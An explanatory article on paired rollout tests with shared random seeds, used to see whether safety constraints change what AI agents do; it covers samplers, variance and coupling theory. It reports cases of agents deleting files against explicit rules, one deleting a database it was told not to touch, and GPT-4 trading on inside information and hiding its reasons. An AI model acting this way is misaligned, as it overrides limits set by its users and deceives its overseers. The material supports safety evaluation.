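# Paired rollouts with shared random seeds for finding where constrained and unconstrained AI agents diverge

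## The comparison, and why two runs differ even without a constraint

A paired rollout test checks whether a safety rule changes what an AI agent does. An agent here is an AI system that acts in steps and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. For example, it might open a file, read the contents, change a line, run a program, and read the error message. A rollout, or run, is one complete execution of a task, from first input to final state, and a trace is the written record of a run. The tester runs the agent on the same task with and without the rule, using the same random numbers for both runs, and looks for the first step where the traces differ. The two versions of the agent are the arms of the test.

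A coding agent might be asked to repair a program that no longer compiles, once with the instruction "never delete files" and once without it. With the rule, the agent moves an outdated cache folder aside and tries again. Without the rule, it deletes the folder. Deletion is a real hazard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and deletion made up 39% of the operations in the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. The obvious interpretation of the two traces is therefore that the rule saved the folder.

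That reading may be right, but the two traces can't support it, because a second run without the rule might also have moved the folder. Agents vary from run to run even when their instructions don't change. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows this with two runs of one unchanged agent on a bug in Django, a web framework. The settings were as close to deterministic as the software allowed. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or fragments of words). At the 94th, one began to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. Their first commands then differed, with one looking inside a single file and the other across a whole directory. The first run put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second fixed the bug. If the agent had been given a rule against deleting files in one of those runs, an observer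 would very likely have attributed the result to the rule.

If the two traces are identical, the constraint made no difference on that task with that seed, but the traces may differ with another seed.

### How an agent produces a run

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in all the text so far, called the context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software, called the sampler, picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the context, and the model computes again. Some of the resulting text is reasoning, and some is tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this shell command". *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's action as a sequence of tokens, which means that one command can depend on dozens of picks. The program around the model, called the harness, carries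 out the command and adds the output to the context. The cycle then repeats, sometimes hundreds of times in a session.

Bjarnason and colleagues write a run as one long string:

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the opening prompt, each G is a stretch of text from the model, each R is the environment's reply, and ⊕ means "followed by". Every G depends on everything to its left, so changing one word alters the probabilities of the next token and can eventually change the command, the reply to it, and everything after. In this notation the context only gets longer, but many working agents summarise their history when the context fills up. The summary can introduce further random differences between runs, or it can omit the rule.

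The sampler draws a random number for each pick from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed arithmetic procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the model gives "move" a probability of 70% and "delete" 30%, and the sampler picks "move" whenever the next number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.7. If the next number is 0.82, the agent deletes. It will delete again on every rerun with that seed, provided the probabilities are the same and the run has drawn as many random numbers by that point.

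Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the sampler picks a token. At temperature 1 the split stays at 70 to 30. At 0.5 it becomes roughly 84 to 16, and at 2 roughly 60 to 40. At zero the sampler always takes the most likely token and uses no random number, so in principle the output is deterministic. The two Django runs used temperature zero.

### Where chance enters

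Seeding the sampler deals with one source of chance, but the environment is another. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, built a simulated back office in which tool calls could fail temporarily, hit a rate limit, or return outdated data. With a fault rate of 25% per call, about three quarters of runs met at least one fault. An agent that meets an error on its second step will take a different path from one that doesn't, even if both have the same instructions. Outside a simulator, a slow server or a changed web page has the same effect. Many tests also use a second language model to play the customer, and that model's sampler adds another source of chance.

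Grading adds randomness to the results without changing the trace. Sakib considers a grader that wrongly fails 10% of correct runs at random. If eight runs are all correct, there is a 57% chance that their grades won't all match. A tester who compares only pass and fail marks could mistake that difference for an effect of the constraint.

The last source of difference is numerical error, which can make two runs differ even at temperature zero. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering study from the AI company Thinking Machines, the usual trigger is server load. A server processes many people's requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order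 of the additions, which shifts the model's probabilities very slightly. This usually doesn't affect the output, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. Sharing a seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed doesn't control server load.

"The same seed" can therefore mean different things. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a test of planning methods, uses one seed per episode to fix the starting state, the noise in what the agent observes and any other randomness in the environment, and a second seed to fix the model's sampling. Sakib's paired runs share the environment's randomness but sample their tokens independently. That suits a study of training, but it would leave a lot of noise in a search for the first difference between runs, so a tester looking for that difference would want to fix both the environment's randomness and the model's sampling.

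### Four forms of constraint

A constraint is a rule meant to limit the agent. Its form determines what the arm without it looks like and where the two traces can first diverge.

A **filter** checks each action after the model has proposed it. The simplest kind blocks the action and returns an error. Pandya and colleagues describe a fuller version with a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and a scheme for replacing the proposed action with that alternative. If the prompt does not mention the filter, the model receives the same text in both arms until the filter first intervenes. With shared random numbers and exact arithmetic, the traces should match token for token until then. However, a filter covers only the actions it can detect. Zhong and colleagues describe command filters that block `rm`, the usual shell command for deletion,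 but miss Python's `os.remove`, which also deletes files.

An **instruction** is text in the prompt, like "never delete files". It is in the context from the start, so it can shift every later probability, including many that have nothing to do with files. The two arms may diverge at the first word of reasoning because a phrase became slightly more likely. To measure the effect of adding any sentence, a tester can include a placebo constraint, a sentence of the same form that should not restrict the behaviour under test. Models can also stop following an instruction as a session goes on. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a set of arbitrary formatting rules at the start of a long debugging session. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and in 33% at turn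 16, but kept including a required incident number every time. Gamage did not test whether compliance with bans on deleting files falls at the same rate, but a short test could overstate an instruction's effect over a long session.

A **budget** caps a quantity such as money, time or tool calls. Sakib's agents could make at most 7 + 2n calls, where n is the number of changes the task required, up to a maximum of 21. If an agent tried to make another call, the simulator refused it and ended the run. A scripted reference agent needed 6.6 calls on average when no faults occurred and never exceeded the budget, so removing the budget would have changed nothing for that agent on those tasks.

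A **penalty in training** changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Training lowers the score of runs that contain the forbidden action, and the weights shift so that such runs become rarer. The tester cannot switch this off afterwards, so the arm without the constraint has to be a different model, ideally one trained the same way but without the penalty. Any probability may differ between the two models. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid the action. The survey of earlier work in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes safety and helpfulness as competing objectives during training, with nothing in the standard method of learning from human ratings to prevent helpfulness from overriding safety.

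### When a constraint binds

A constraint binds if the agent would sometimes have acted differently without it. The wording of the rule and a record of compliance are not enough to establish this. An agent that never deletes anything may be obeying a rule against deletion, or it might not have deleted anything anyway.

A rule is triggered when a run reaches a point where the agent would otherwise do the forbidden thing. If that never happens, the two arms behave alike. They also behave alike if it happens often and the agent does the forbidden thing regardless. For a safety case these are opposite situations, and a test that reports only "no difference between the arms" cannot tell them apart. The number of deletions in each arm can. With invented figures for 100 runs of each:

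| | Runs with a deletion, no rule | Runs with a deletion, rule in place |
|---|---|---|
| Never triggered | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered and ignored | 20 | 20 |
| Binding | 20 | 2 |

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, produced the first and last rows with real agents. They simulated office and computing tasks, such as sorting a mailbox without permission to delete messages, and varied whether the forbidden action was available and whether the rule was still in the agent's context. When the action was unavailable, there were no violations with or without the rule. When it was available, agents took it in 62% of runs with the rule missing and in none with the rule restored, across ten kinds of task.

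Giving an agent the opportunity to break a rule may not be enough to test the rule. In *Concordat* (2026), customer-service agents had to get an explicit yes before changing a booking. The standard agent never broke this rule with cooperative customers, but when customers pressed for speed, the same agent running on Anthropic's Haiku model broke it in 29 of 128 runs.

The middle row has many real examples. Zhong and colleagues count 56 reports in which the model did not follow an explicit instruction. In 38 the agent ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of a shortened context (some reports involve both). The second group needs separate treatment in a test, because the agent no longer has the constraint. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes an agent that ignored its instruction. It had a standing rule against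 destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, but deleted a database volume that nobody had asked it to touch. It then quoted the rule and called the deletion far worse than anything on the list. This confession is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, since it is more text from the same model, but it shows that the rule was still in the context.

Binding is also a matter of degree. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure from its manager, traded on inside information and hid its reasons. Strong prohibitions in the prompt were binding in that they made the deception less common, but they did not end it.

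### The design in five steps

1. **Fix the task and the seed.** Restore the same files and starting state for each run, and seed every source of chance that a seed can reach. Simulation specialists call this common random numbers. Haas (2020), in *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques*, gives the intuition: comparisons get sharper when both systems meet the same random fluctuations.

2. **Run both arms.** The constraint should be the only difference. Model version, temperature, tools and server settings stay as they are.

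3. **Align the traces.** An instruction makes one prompt longer, so the 200th token of one trace does not correspond to the 200th of the other. Count from the first token the model produces, or line up the actions one by one if the wording of the reasoning does not matter.

4. **Find the first difference.** Bjarnason and colleagues define it for tokens as the smallest position k at which the two traces disagree. The same definition works for actions, and the answer is often later, because two runs can phrase their reasoning differently and still issue the same command.

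5. **Compare with the noise floor.** This is how much two runs of the same unchanged agent differ under the same test conditions. Run the unconstrained agent against itself, with the same seed, and record how often and how early those pairs part.

Testers often skip the fifth step because it requires extra runs and yields no result of its own. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, shows why the step is needed. Its main experiment ran each version of an agent once per bug and applied a standard test for paired outcomes. That test treats each outcome as fixed, so it cannot show how much a second run would have differed. The researchers therefore repeated some of the runs to compare the difference between versions with the difference between repeats.

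The noise floor also determines how much the tester can conclude from a single pair. If the tester controlled every source of chance, the unchanged agent would repeat itself exactly and the floor would be zero. If one run in a pair then moved the folder and the other deleted it, that pair would be enough to show that adding the sentence had changed the run. If any source of chance is left uncontrolled, as is usually the case on a shared server, the tester has to run many pairs and check whether runs with and without the sentence diverge more often, or earlier, than repeated runs of the unchanged agent do.

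## Theory: how pairing reduces the noise in a comparison

The number of pairs a tester needs depends on how much the difference between the arms varies from pair to pair. Sharing random numbers can greatly reduce that variation, but in some systems it makes the comparison noisier.

### The variance of a difference

Let X be 1 if the unconstrained run fails, for example by deleting a file the agent should have kept, and 0 otherwise. Let Y be the same for the constrained run. The tester wants the average of X − Y, which is how much the constraint lowers the failure rate.

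Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If E stands for an average over many repetitions, and μ_X and μ_Y are the means of X and Y, then

Var(X − Y) = E[((X − μ_X) − (Y − μ_Y))²]

Multiplying out the square gives

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The first two terms are the variances of the two arms. The third contains the covariance, E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)], which is positive if the two runs of a pair tend to fail together, zero if their failures are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fail when the other succeeds. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, point out that the person running the simulation controls only the third term, because the systems under comparison fix the first two. Independent runs make the covariance zero, and common random numbers are meant to make it positive. With n pairs, the variance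 of the average difference is Var(X − Y)/n. Its square root is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth.

For example, a shared seed might make a tool time out on the third call in both runs. If both runs then fail, the difference in outcome is 0, so the timeout adds no noise to the comparison. With separate seeds, the timeout could occur in only one run, and the resulting difference would look like an effect of the constraint.

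Pairing does not change what the tester is estimating. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, E[X − Y] = E[X] − E[Y], whether or not X and Y are related. Each arm also fails as often as it would on its own, because its random numbers still come from the same generator. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) states that sharing a seed between language models changes which outputs occur together, but not how likely each model is to produce any given output.

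Lowering the temperature also reduces noise, but it changes the agent being measured and can shift its average score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly varies by question, spread evenly between one third and one. At temperature 1, the model scores two thirds on average. At temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer, and the average rises to three quarters.

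### A worked example

Suppose the agent fails in 30% of runs without the constraint and 25% with it. A yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the variance is 0.21 without the constraint and 0.1875 with it. If the runs are independent, the variance of the difference between the two outcomes is the sum, 0.3975.

Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances), so it lies between −1 and 1. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.6, their covariance is 0.6 × √(0.21 × 0.1875), or about 0.119, and the variance of the difference is 0.3975 − 2 × 0.119, or about 0.159. That is 60% lower than with independent runs, so the tester needs about 60% fewer pairs for the same precision. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a difference.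 By that formula, an 80% chance of detecting this five-point drop at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,250 pairs of independent runs or about 500 correlated pairs.

The expected results in 100 pairs show where the saving comes from:

| | Independent | Correlation 0.6 | Highest possible correlation (0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs fail | 7.5 | 19.4 | 25 |
| Only the unconstrained run fails | 22.5 | 10.6 | 5 |
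| Only the constrained run fails | 17.5 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Neither run fails | 52.5 | 64.4 | 70 |
| Variance per pair | 0.3975 | 0.159 | 0.0475 |

The failure rates are 30% and 25% in every column. Only the number of pairs with different outcomes changes, from 40 to about 16 to 5. For yes/no outcomes, the variance of the paired difference is the share of pairs with different outcomes minus the square of the average difference, here 0.05² = 0.0025. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, uses only the pairs with different outcomes.

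The correlation can't reach 1 because the two failure rates differ. Kotawala's limits for these rates are about 0.88 and −0.38. At the upper limit, the unconstrained agent fails on every task and seed where the constrained agent fails. At the lower limit, the two agents never fail on the same task and seed, the variance rises to 0.5475, and the tester needs 38% more pairs than with independent runs.

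### Shared tasks and shared seeds

The two runs of a pair share a task as well as a seed, and each contributes to the covariance:

Cov(X, Y) = (covariance of the two arms' average results across tasks) + (average covariance within a task)

The first term is positive if the same tasks are hard for both arms. Using the same tasks gives this benefit even with different seeds, and most statistical work on language models relies on it. Miller assumes that once the question is fixed, the remaining random variation in the two models' results is unrelated, which makes the second term zero. Sharing seeds is an attempt to make the second term positive too.

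Within-task noise can be much larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In one comparison of two models during training, on software repair tasks, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. The comparison was already paired by task, so nearly all the remaining noise was prediction noise, which sharing tasks could not remove.

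Wang's remedy is to average over many answers to each question. He considers fixing the seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. This objection is weaker when the constraint is a filter, a budget or an instruction, since both arms then use the same model. It applies fully when the constraint is a training penalty.

A shared seed can produce a strong correlation even between systems that have learned different behaviour. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy of 100 households in which a government learned its own tax policy, with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one set of runs, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. Analysing the runs in pairs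 gave a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.052 to a fall of 0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave a wider interval, from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, which includes zero.

Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government learned, and that the basic income only adjusted the policy within that regime. If so, pairing worked because the intervention preserved the seed's main effects. A safety constraint that changes an agent's path at its second step may not preserve them.

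### When pairing is guaranteed to help

Common random numbers come from operations research, where people simulate queues, factories and warehouses to compare designs. The method is one of several variance reduction techniques, which aim to get a more precise answer from the same amount of computing. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* (1975) combined it with a technique that replaces each random number u with 1 − u in a second run of the same system. This created unwanted negative correlations between the systems being compared. No choice of technique was always best, so the paper proposed starting with pilot runs.

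Heidelberger and Iglehart (1978), in *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers*, still described the method as simulation folklore and knew of few studies that had measured the savings. They studied regenerative processes, which keep returning to a state from which they start afresh, as a queue does whenever it empties. Their theorem guarantees that the covariance will not be negative if three conditions hold:

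- In each system, a higher state now never makes high states less likely at the next step.
- The simulator converts random numbers into outcomes so that a larger number never gives a lower state.
- The quantity of interest rises with the state in both systems, or falls with it in both.

Under these conditions, each system's result is a function of the same independent random numbers, and the two functions move in the same direction, so the results can't be negatively correlated. In a single queue, for example, a customer's wait is the previous customer's wait plus the previous customer's service time, minus the gap between their arrivals, or zero if that is negative. A longer service can therefore lengthen later waits but never shorten them, whichever version of the queue the tester simulates.

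In Heidelberger and Iglehart's calculations for queues with limited room and for repair shops, using shared random numbers reduced the variance to between 3% and 19% of the variance with independent runs. They expected a similar result for inventory policies, since it seems fairer to test two policies on the same customers, but the variance was still 96% to 97% of the independent figure.

They attributed the reduced correlation to the reorder threshold. Suppose shop A restocks to 10 units whenever its stock falls below 6, and shop B restocks to 11 whenever its stock falls below 5. A has 6 units and B has 9. If nobody buys anything, the stocks stay at 6 and 9. If one customer buys one unit from each, A drops to 5 and restocks to 10, while B drops to 8. The same sale raises one stock and lowers the other, which reduces the correlation between them.

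In *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, Wright and Ramsay (1979) simulated a typical inventory model and compared policies on the same random inputs. The policies' results were negatively correlated, so sharing the numbers gave a higher variance than independent runs would have. Wright and Ramsay also tried giving each random input its own stream of numbers and using the same streams for every policy, which usually, but not always, reduced the variance most. Separate streams stop an extra draw for one input from shifting the numbers for another, but they can't remove a threshold effect like the one in the two shops, where the demand already matches perfectly.

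Glasserman and Yao looked for conditions that cover more kinds of system. They emphasise two properties. Monotonicity means that both systems respond in the same direction to a change in the random inputs, and continuity means that similar inputs give similar outputs. Because many systems have no natural order of states, they examined the timing of events instead. They proved that sharing numbers helps, for measures that rise with the event times, if the simulation meets two requirements:

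- **Noninterruption:** one event never cancels another that is already scheduled.
- **Permutability:** if the same events happen in a different order, the same kinds of event are pending afterwards.

The simulator must also convert random numbers into durations in a consistent direction, as in Heidelberger and Iglehart's theorem. Event times then depend on the random durations only through addition, maximums and minimums, which are all monotone and continuous. Under these conditions, using the same random numbers in both systems is also the best way to link each draw in one system with the corresponding draw in the other.

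A queue that serves two classes of job breaks the second requirement, because the next job to finish belongs to whichever class arrived first. Speeding up the arrivals of one class can delay the other, so shared random numbers may raise the variance. Glasserman and Yao advise checking what happens when events change order.

### Why agents often fall outside these guarantees

An agent built on a language model can break these conditions at almost any step. In the earlier example, a higher random number led the sampler to pick "delete" over "move", but at the next token a higher number might pick "folder" over "file". Tokens have no order from low to high, so a larger random number doesn't consistently push both arms in the same direction.

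Continuity also fails, because a small change in the action probabilities can lead to a very different outcome. Suppose adding a sentence to the prompt raises the probability that the agent chooses "move" for a folder, rather than "delete", from 0.70 to 0.72. A random number of 0.71 then gives "delete" without the sentence and "move" with it. Actions can also cancel later events, since deleting a file prevents the agent from reading it and exhausting a budget ends the run.

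These conditions guarantee a gain, but pairing may still help without them. Two runs that stay identical to the end have the same outcome, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on monotonicity. With the failure rates in the worked example, independent runs disagree in 40% of pairs. If more than 60% of pairs never diverge when the runs are paired, fewer than 40% can disagree, so pairing must lower the variance whatever happens in the other pairs. A filter that rarely intervenes could meet this condition if the tester controls the other sources of chance. An instruction often won't, because it can change the first sentence of the agent's reasoning.

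When a positive correlation isn't guaranteed, the tester has to measure it. *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a chapter of a simulation textbook, recommends checking the correlation in the pilot runs and abandoning shared random numbers if it is negative. The pilot must include both arms, because pairs of the unchanged agent, which the tester needs for the noise floor, would make sharing look safe even if it raised the variance of the comparison between the arms. *Cord* (2026), a paper on generating text with language models, proves that sharing randomness never raises the variance when both sides of a comparison come from the same distribution. For any given random draw, both sides then have the same expected score, so the covariance is the variance of that expected score across draws and can't be negative.

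### Why the pair is the unit of analysis

Two runs that share random numbers form one observation. The tester should calculate the difference within each pair, D = X − Y, and then the average and standard deviation of those differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs, so 100 pairs count as 100 observations, not 200. Treating the runs as independent leaves out the covariance, which overstates the uncertainty if the covariance is positive, as in Sharma's economy, and understates it if the covariance is negative.

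A placebo arm on the same seeds adds a third linked run to each pair. *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* handles several linked runs with a regression that allows any pattern of covariance between them. To compare only two arms, such as constraint and placebo, the tester can still use the difference between them on each seed.

The pairs must also be independent. In a fully controlled setup, running the same task with the same seed 100 times gives the same difference every time. The calculated standard error would be zero, even though the tester would have only one observation.

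Reusing a few seeds across many tasks causes a milder form of this error. Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks with each of five seeds, for 1,000 pairs, and the seed determines when tools fail. If seed 3 causes an early outage, it may affect the difference between the arms on all 200 tasks. Miller gives a formula for standard errors when observations come in related groups. For groups of equal size m, whose members have correlation r with one another, it multiplies the usual variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. Here m is 200, so even a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The 1,000 pairs then give only as much precision as about 91 independent pairs, and the true standard error is about 3.3 times what the tester would report by treating all the pairs as independent. Miller found an error of similar size in a real reading test with 9,622 questions but only 588 passages,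 where allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error.

Using a new seed for every pair avoids this problem. Repeating the same tasks with many seeds creates a similar problem because results from the same task are related, so Miller recommends averaging each task's results before calculating the standard error. Extra seeds make each task's average more precise, but they can't show how the constraint would perform on other tasks.

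New seeds take little compute if they control only the sampler or a simulated environment. They take much more when the penalty is applied in training, because each new training seed requires training two more models. Wang notes that randomness in a training run affects all the questions together, unlike randomness in sampling an answer. A tester who trains one model with the penalty and one without can learn a lot about those two models by running thousands of tasks, but still has only one pair as evidence of what the penalty does in general.

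## Theory: when the same random numbers lead to different choices

How much a shared seed helps depends on how often it leads both arms to the same choice. That depends on the sampler as well as the agent's probabilities. Two samplers can give every option the same probability and still differ in how often the same seed leads to a new choice when a constraint changes those probabilities.

A coupling is any way of drawing two random choices together without changing the probabilities of either. Drawing them independently is one coupling. Giving both arms the same random numbers is another, and its effect depends on the sampler.

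### Two samplers

Suppose the coding agent has found the outdated cache folder. It deletes the folder (option A) with probability 0.2, moves it aside (B) with probability 0.5, and leaves it alone (C) with probability 0.3. For now, each option counts as a single choice, although a real command takes several tokens.

Inverse-CDF sampling uses one random number per choice. CDF stands for cumulative distribution function, the running total of the probabilities.

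1. Put the options in a fixed order, here A, B, C.
2. Cut the line from 0 to 1 into intervals as long as the probabilities. A gets 0 to 0.2, B gets 0.2 to 0.7, and C gets 0.7 to 1.
3. Draw a number between 0 and 1 and take the option whose interval contains it. A draw of 0.65 gives B.

Gumbel-max sampling uses a separate random number for every option. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe the steps:

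1. Draw a number u between 0 and 1 for each option.
2. Convert it into noise, g = −ln(−ln u). Statisticians call the distribution of these values the Gumbel distribution.
3. Add g to the natural logarithm of the option's probability and take the option with the largest sum.

If the random numbers are 0.80 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C, the noise values are 1.50, 0.09 and 0.37. The sums are −0.11, −0.61 and −0.84. A has the largest sum, so the agent deletes the folder, although deletion was its least likely option.

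We can see why this procedure gives each option the right probability by treating the choice as a race. Choosing the option with the largest ln p + g is the same as choosing the one with the smallest −ln(u)/p, which behaves like a random finishing time. Each option runs at a rate equal to its probability p, and its chance of finishing first is its rate divided by the total of all the rates. The probabilities add up to 1, so that chance is p.

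Testers may already be using this sampler without choosing it. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, PyTorch, a software library that many language models run on, uses a version of Gumbel-max by default for such choices.

### How often two choices can agree

Write pᵢ for the probability of option i without the constraint and qᵢ for its probability with the constraint. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is

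D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

D is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. If a filter removes A before the choice and rescales the probabilities of B and C to add up to 1, B rises to 0.625 and C to 0.375, so D = ½(0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075) = 0.2.

No coupling can make the two arms agree with probability above 1 − D. The probability that both arms choose option i is at most the smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ, and these smaller values add up to 1 − D over all options. In the example, the sum is 0 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

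A tester can reach this limit by using both sets of probabilities. The first arm draws its option. The second arm keeps that option with probability qᵢ/pᵢ, or always if qᵢ is larger, and otherwise draws from the options whose probability rose. But the second arm's choice then depends on the first arm's probabilities. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, describe this problem in a method that speeds up a large language model by letting a small one guess its next tokens. Replacing the small model changed the large model's output, even with the same seed. In a paired test, the constrained run could likewise change depending on whether the tester compared it with the unconstrained arm or the placebo arm.

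With Gumbel-max, each arm needs only its own probabilities and the shared noise, so its run stays the same whichever arm the tester compares it with. Daliri and colleagues prove that the two arms then agree with probability

Pr(agree) = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ) ≥ (1 − D)/(1 + D)

where j runs over the options that are possible in both arms.

The race gives an exact formula for the probability of agreement. Option j wins in both arms if, for every rival i, −ln(uⱼ) is smaller than −ln(uᵢ) divided by the larger of pᵢ/pⱼ and qᵢ/qⱼ. Each −ln(u) is a random waiting time with rate 1, and dividing it by a number multiplies its rate by that number. Option j therefore has rate 1, and each rival has a rate equal to the larger of its two ratios. The chance that option j finishes first is 1 divided by the sum of all the rates, including its own. Adding these chances over all options gives the probability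 of agreement.

The lower bound means that Gumbel-max disagreement is at most 2D/(1 + D), which is less than twice the unavoidable minimum of D. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) proves that no method in which each arm sees only its own probabilities can guarantee a lower limit on disagreement than 2D/(1 + D).

Daliri and colleagues have a short proof for D = ½. It uses three arms and three equally likely options. Each arm has a different option blocked and chooses each of the other two with probability ½. The three arms can never all choose the same option, because each option is blocked in one of them. At most one of the three possible pairs of arms can therefore agree on any draw, so at least one pair agrees no more than a third of the time. The bound gives the same figure, (1 − ½)/(1 + ½) = ⅓.

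This worst case may be uncommon in practice. When Daliri and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of a large and a small Gemma model, Gumbel-max agreement was often close to the maximum of 1 − D.

Both samplers reach the maximum when there are only two options. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019), a survey of shared-randomness methods, uses the same one-number rule as the earlier "move" or "delete" example, in which the arms disagree only if the number falls between the two probabilities. The choice of sampler matters only when there are three or more options.

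### A filter changes only the blocked choices

The table shows how often the two arms disagree when the filter removes A. Every row has the same probabilities within each arm.

| Coupling | Unconstrained agent picks A | Arms pick B and C | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.575 |
| Inverse-CDF, order A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| Inverse-CDF, order A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
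| Inverse-CDF, order B, A, C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the unconstrained agent picks A, the two agents must diverge, because the filtered agent can't pick A. The other disagreements come from the sampler. In the order A, B, C, removing A moves the remaining intervals, so that B runs from 0 to 0.625 and C from 0.625 to 1. A draw of 0.65 gives B without the filter and C with it, so the two traces differ even though neither agent chose to delete anything. A tester could choose a better order for this filter, but a language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens in a fixed order, and no single order suits every constraint.

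Under Gumbel-max, the arms part exactly when the unconstrained agent picks A. The proof has two cases:

- If the unconstrained agent picks B, B has the largest sum of all three. Rescaling divides the probabilities of B and C by the same number, 0.8, which adds the same amount, −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, to both of their sums. B therefore still beats C, and removing A can't make B lose. The same argument holds if the agent picks C.
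- If the unconstrained agent picks A, the filtered agent has to pick something else, so the arms differ.

With the random numbers from the earlier example, the unconstrained agent deletes the folder. In the filtered arm, the sums for B and C rise to −0.38 and −0.61, so the agent moves the folder instead.

The proof works for any number of options and any set of blocked ones. If the tester controls every other source of chance, the first divergence is the first point where the unconstrained agent makes a blocked choice. The tester can find that point from the unconstrained trace alone, but still needs the constrained run to learn what the constrained agent does instead and how its task ends.

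Two details of the software can break this result. One is top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely options, up to a chosen total probability, and discards the rest. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) points out that top-p fits easily into Gumbel-max, since the sampler takes the largest sum among the options it keeps. But it matters whether the filter runs before or after top-p. Suppose the sampler keeps the smallest set of options with a total above 0.6. Without the filter, it keeps B and C. If the filter removes A first, B's probability rises to 0.625, so the sampler keeps only B. The filtered agent then always picks B, while the unconstrained agent picks C in 37.5% of cases. The two agents diverge in those cases even though top-p alone would have excluded A. Applying the filter after top-p avoids the problem.

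The arms can also disagree on permitted commands, because commands consist of several tokens. Suppose a filter forbids `rm cache`, which has probability 0.2, but allows `rm log` (0.1) and `mv cache` (0.7). If it rescales the probabilities of whole commands, the chance that the first token is `rm` falls from 0.3 to 0.125. A sampler that adds noise token by token can then start the unconstrained command with `rm` and the filtered one with `mv`, even if the unconstrained agent goes on to choose the permitted `rm log`. The arms disagree on about 26% of commands, although only 20% are forbidden. A filter that blocks only complete commands doesn't have this problem.

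### An instruction changes other choices too

Now suppose the tester replaces the filter with the sentence "avoid deleting files". The probabilities of A, B and C shift from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40. D is only 0.1, half its value for the filter. The formula gives an agreement of about 0.887 under Gumbel-max, so the arms disagree in about 0.113 of cases:

| | Picks A with instruction | Picks B with instruction | Picks C with instruction |
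|---|---|---|---|
| **Picks A without it** | 0.150 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| **Picks B without it** | 0 | 0.437 | 0.063 |
| **Picks C without it** | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |

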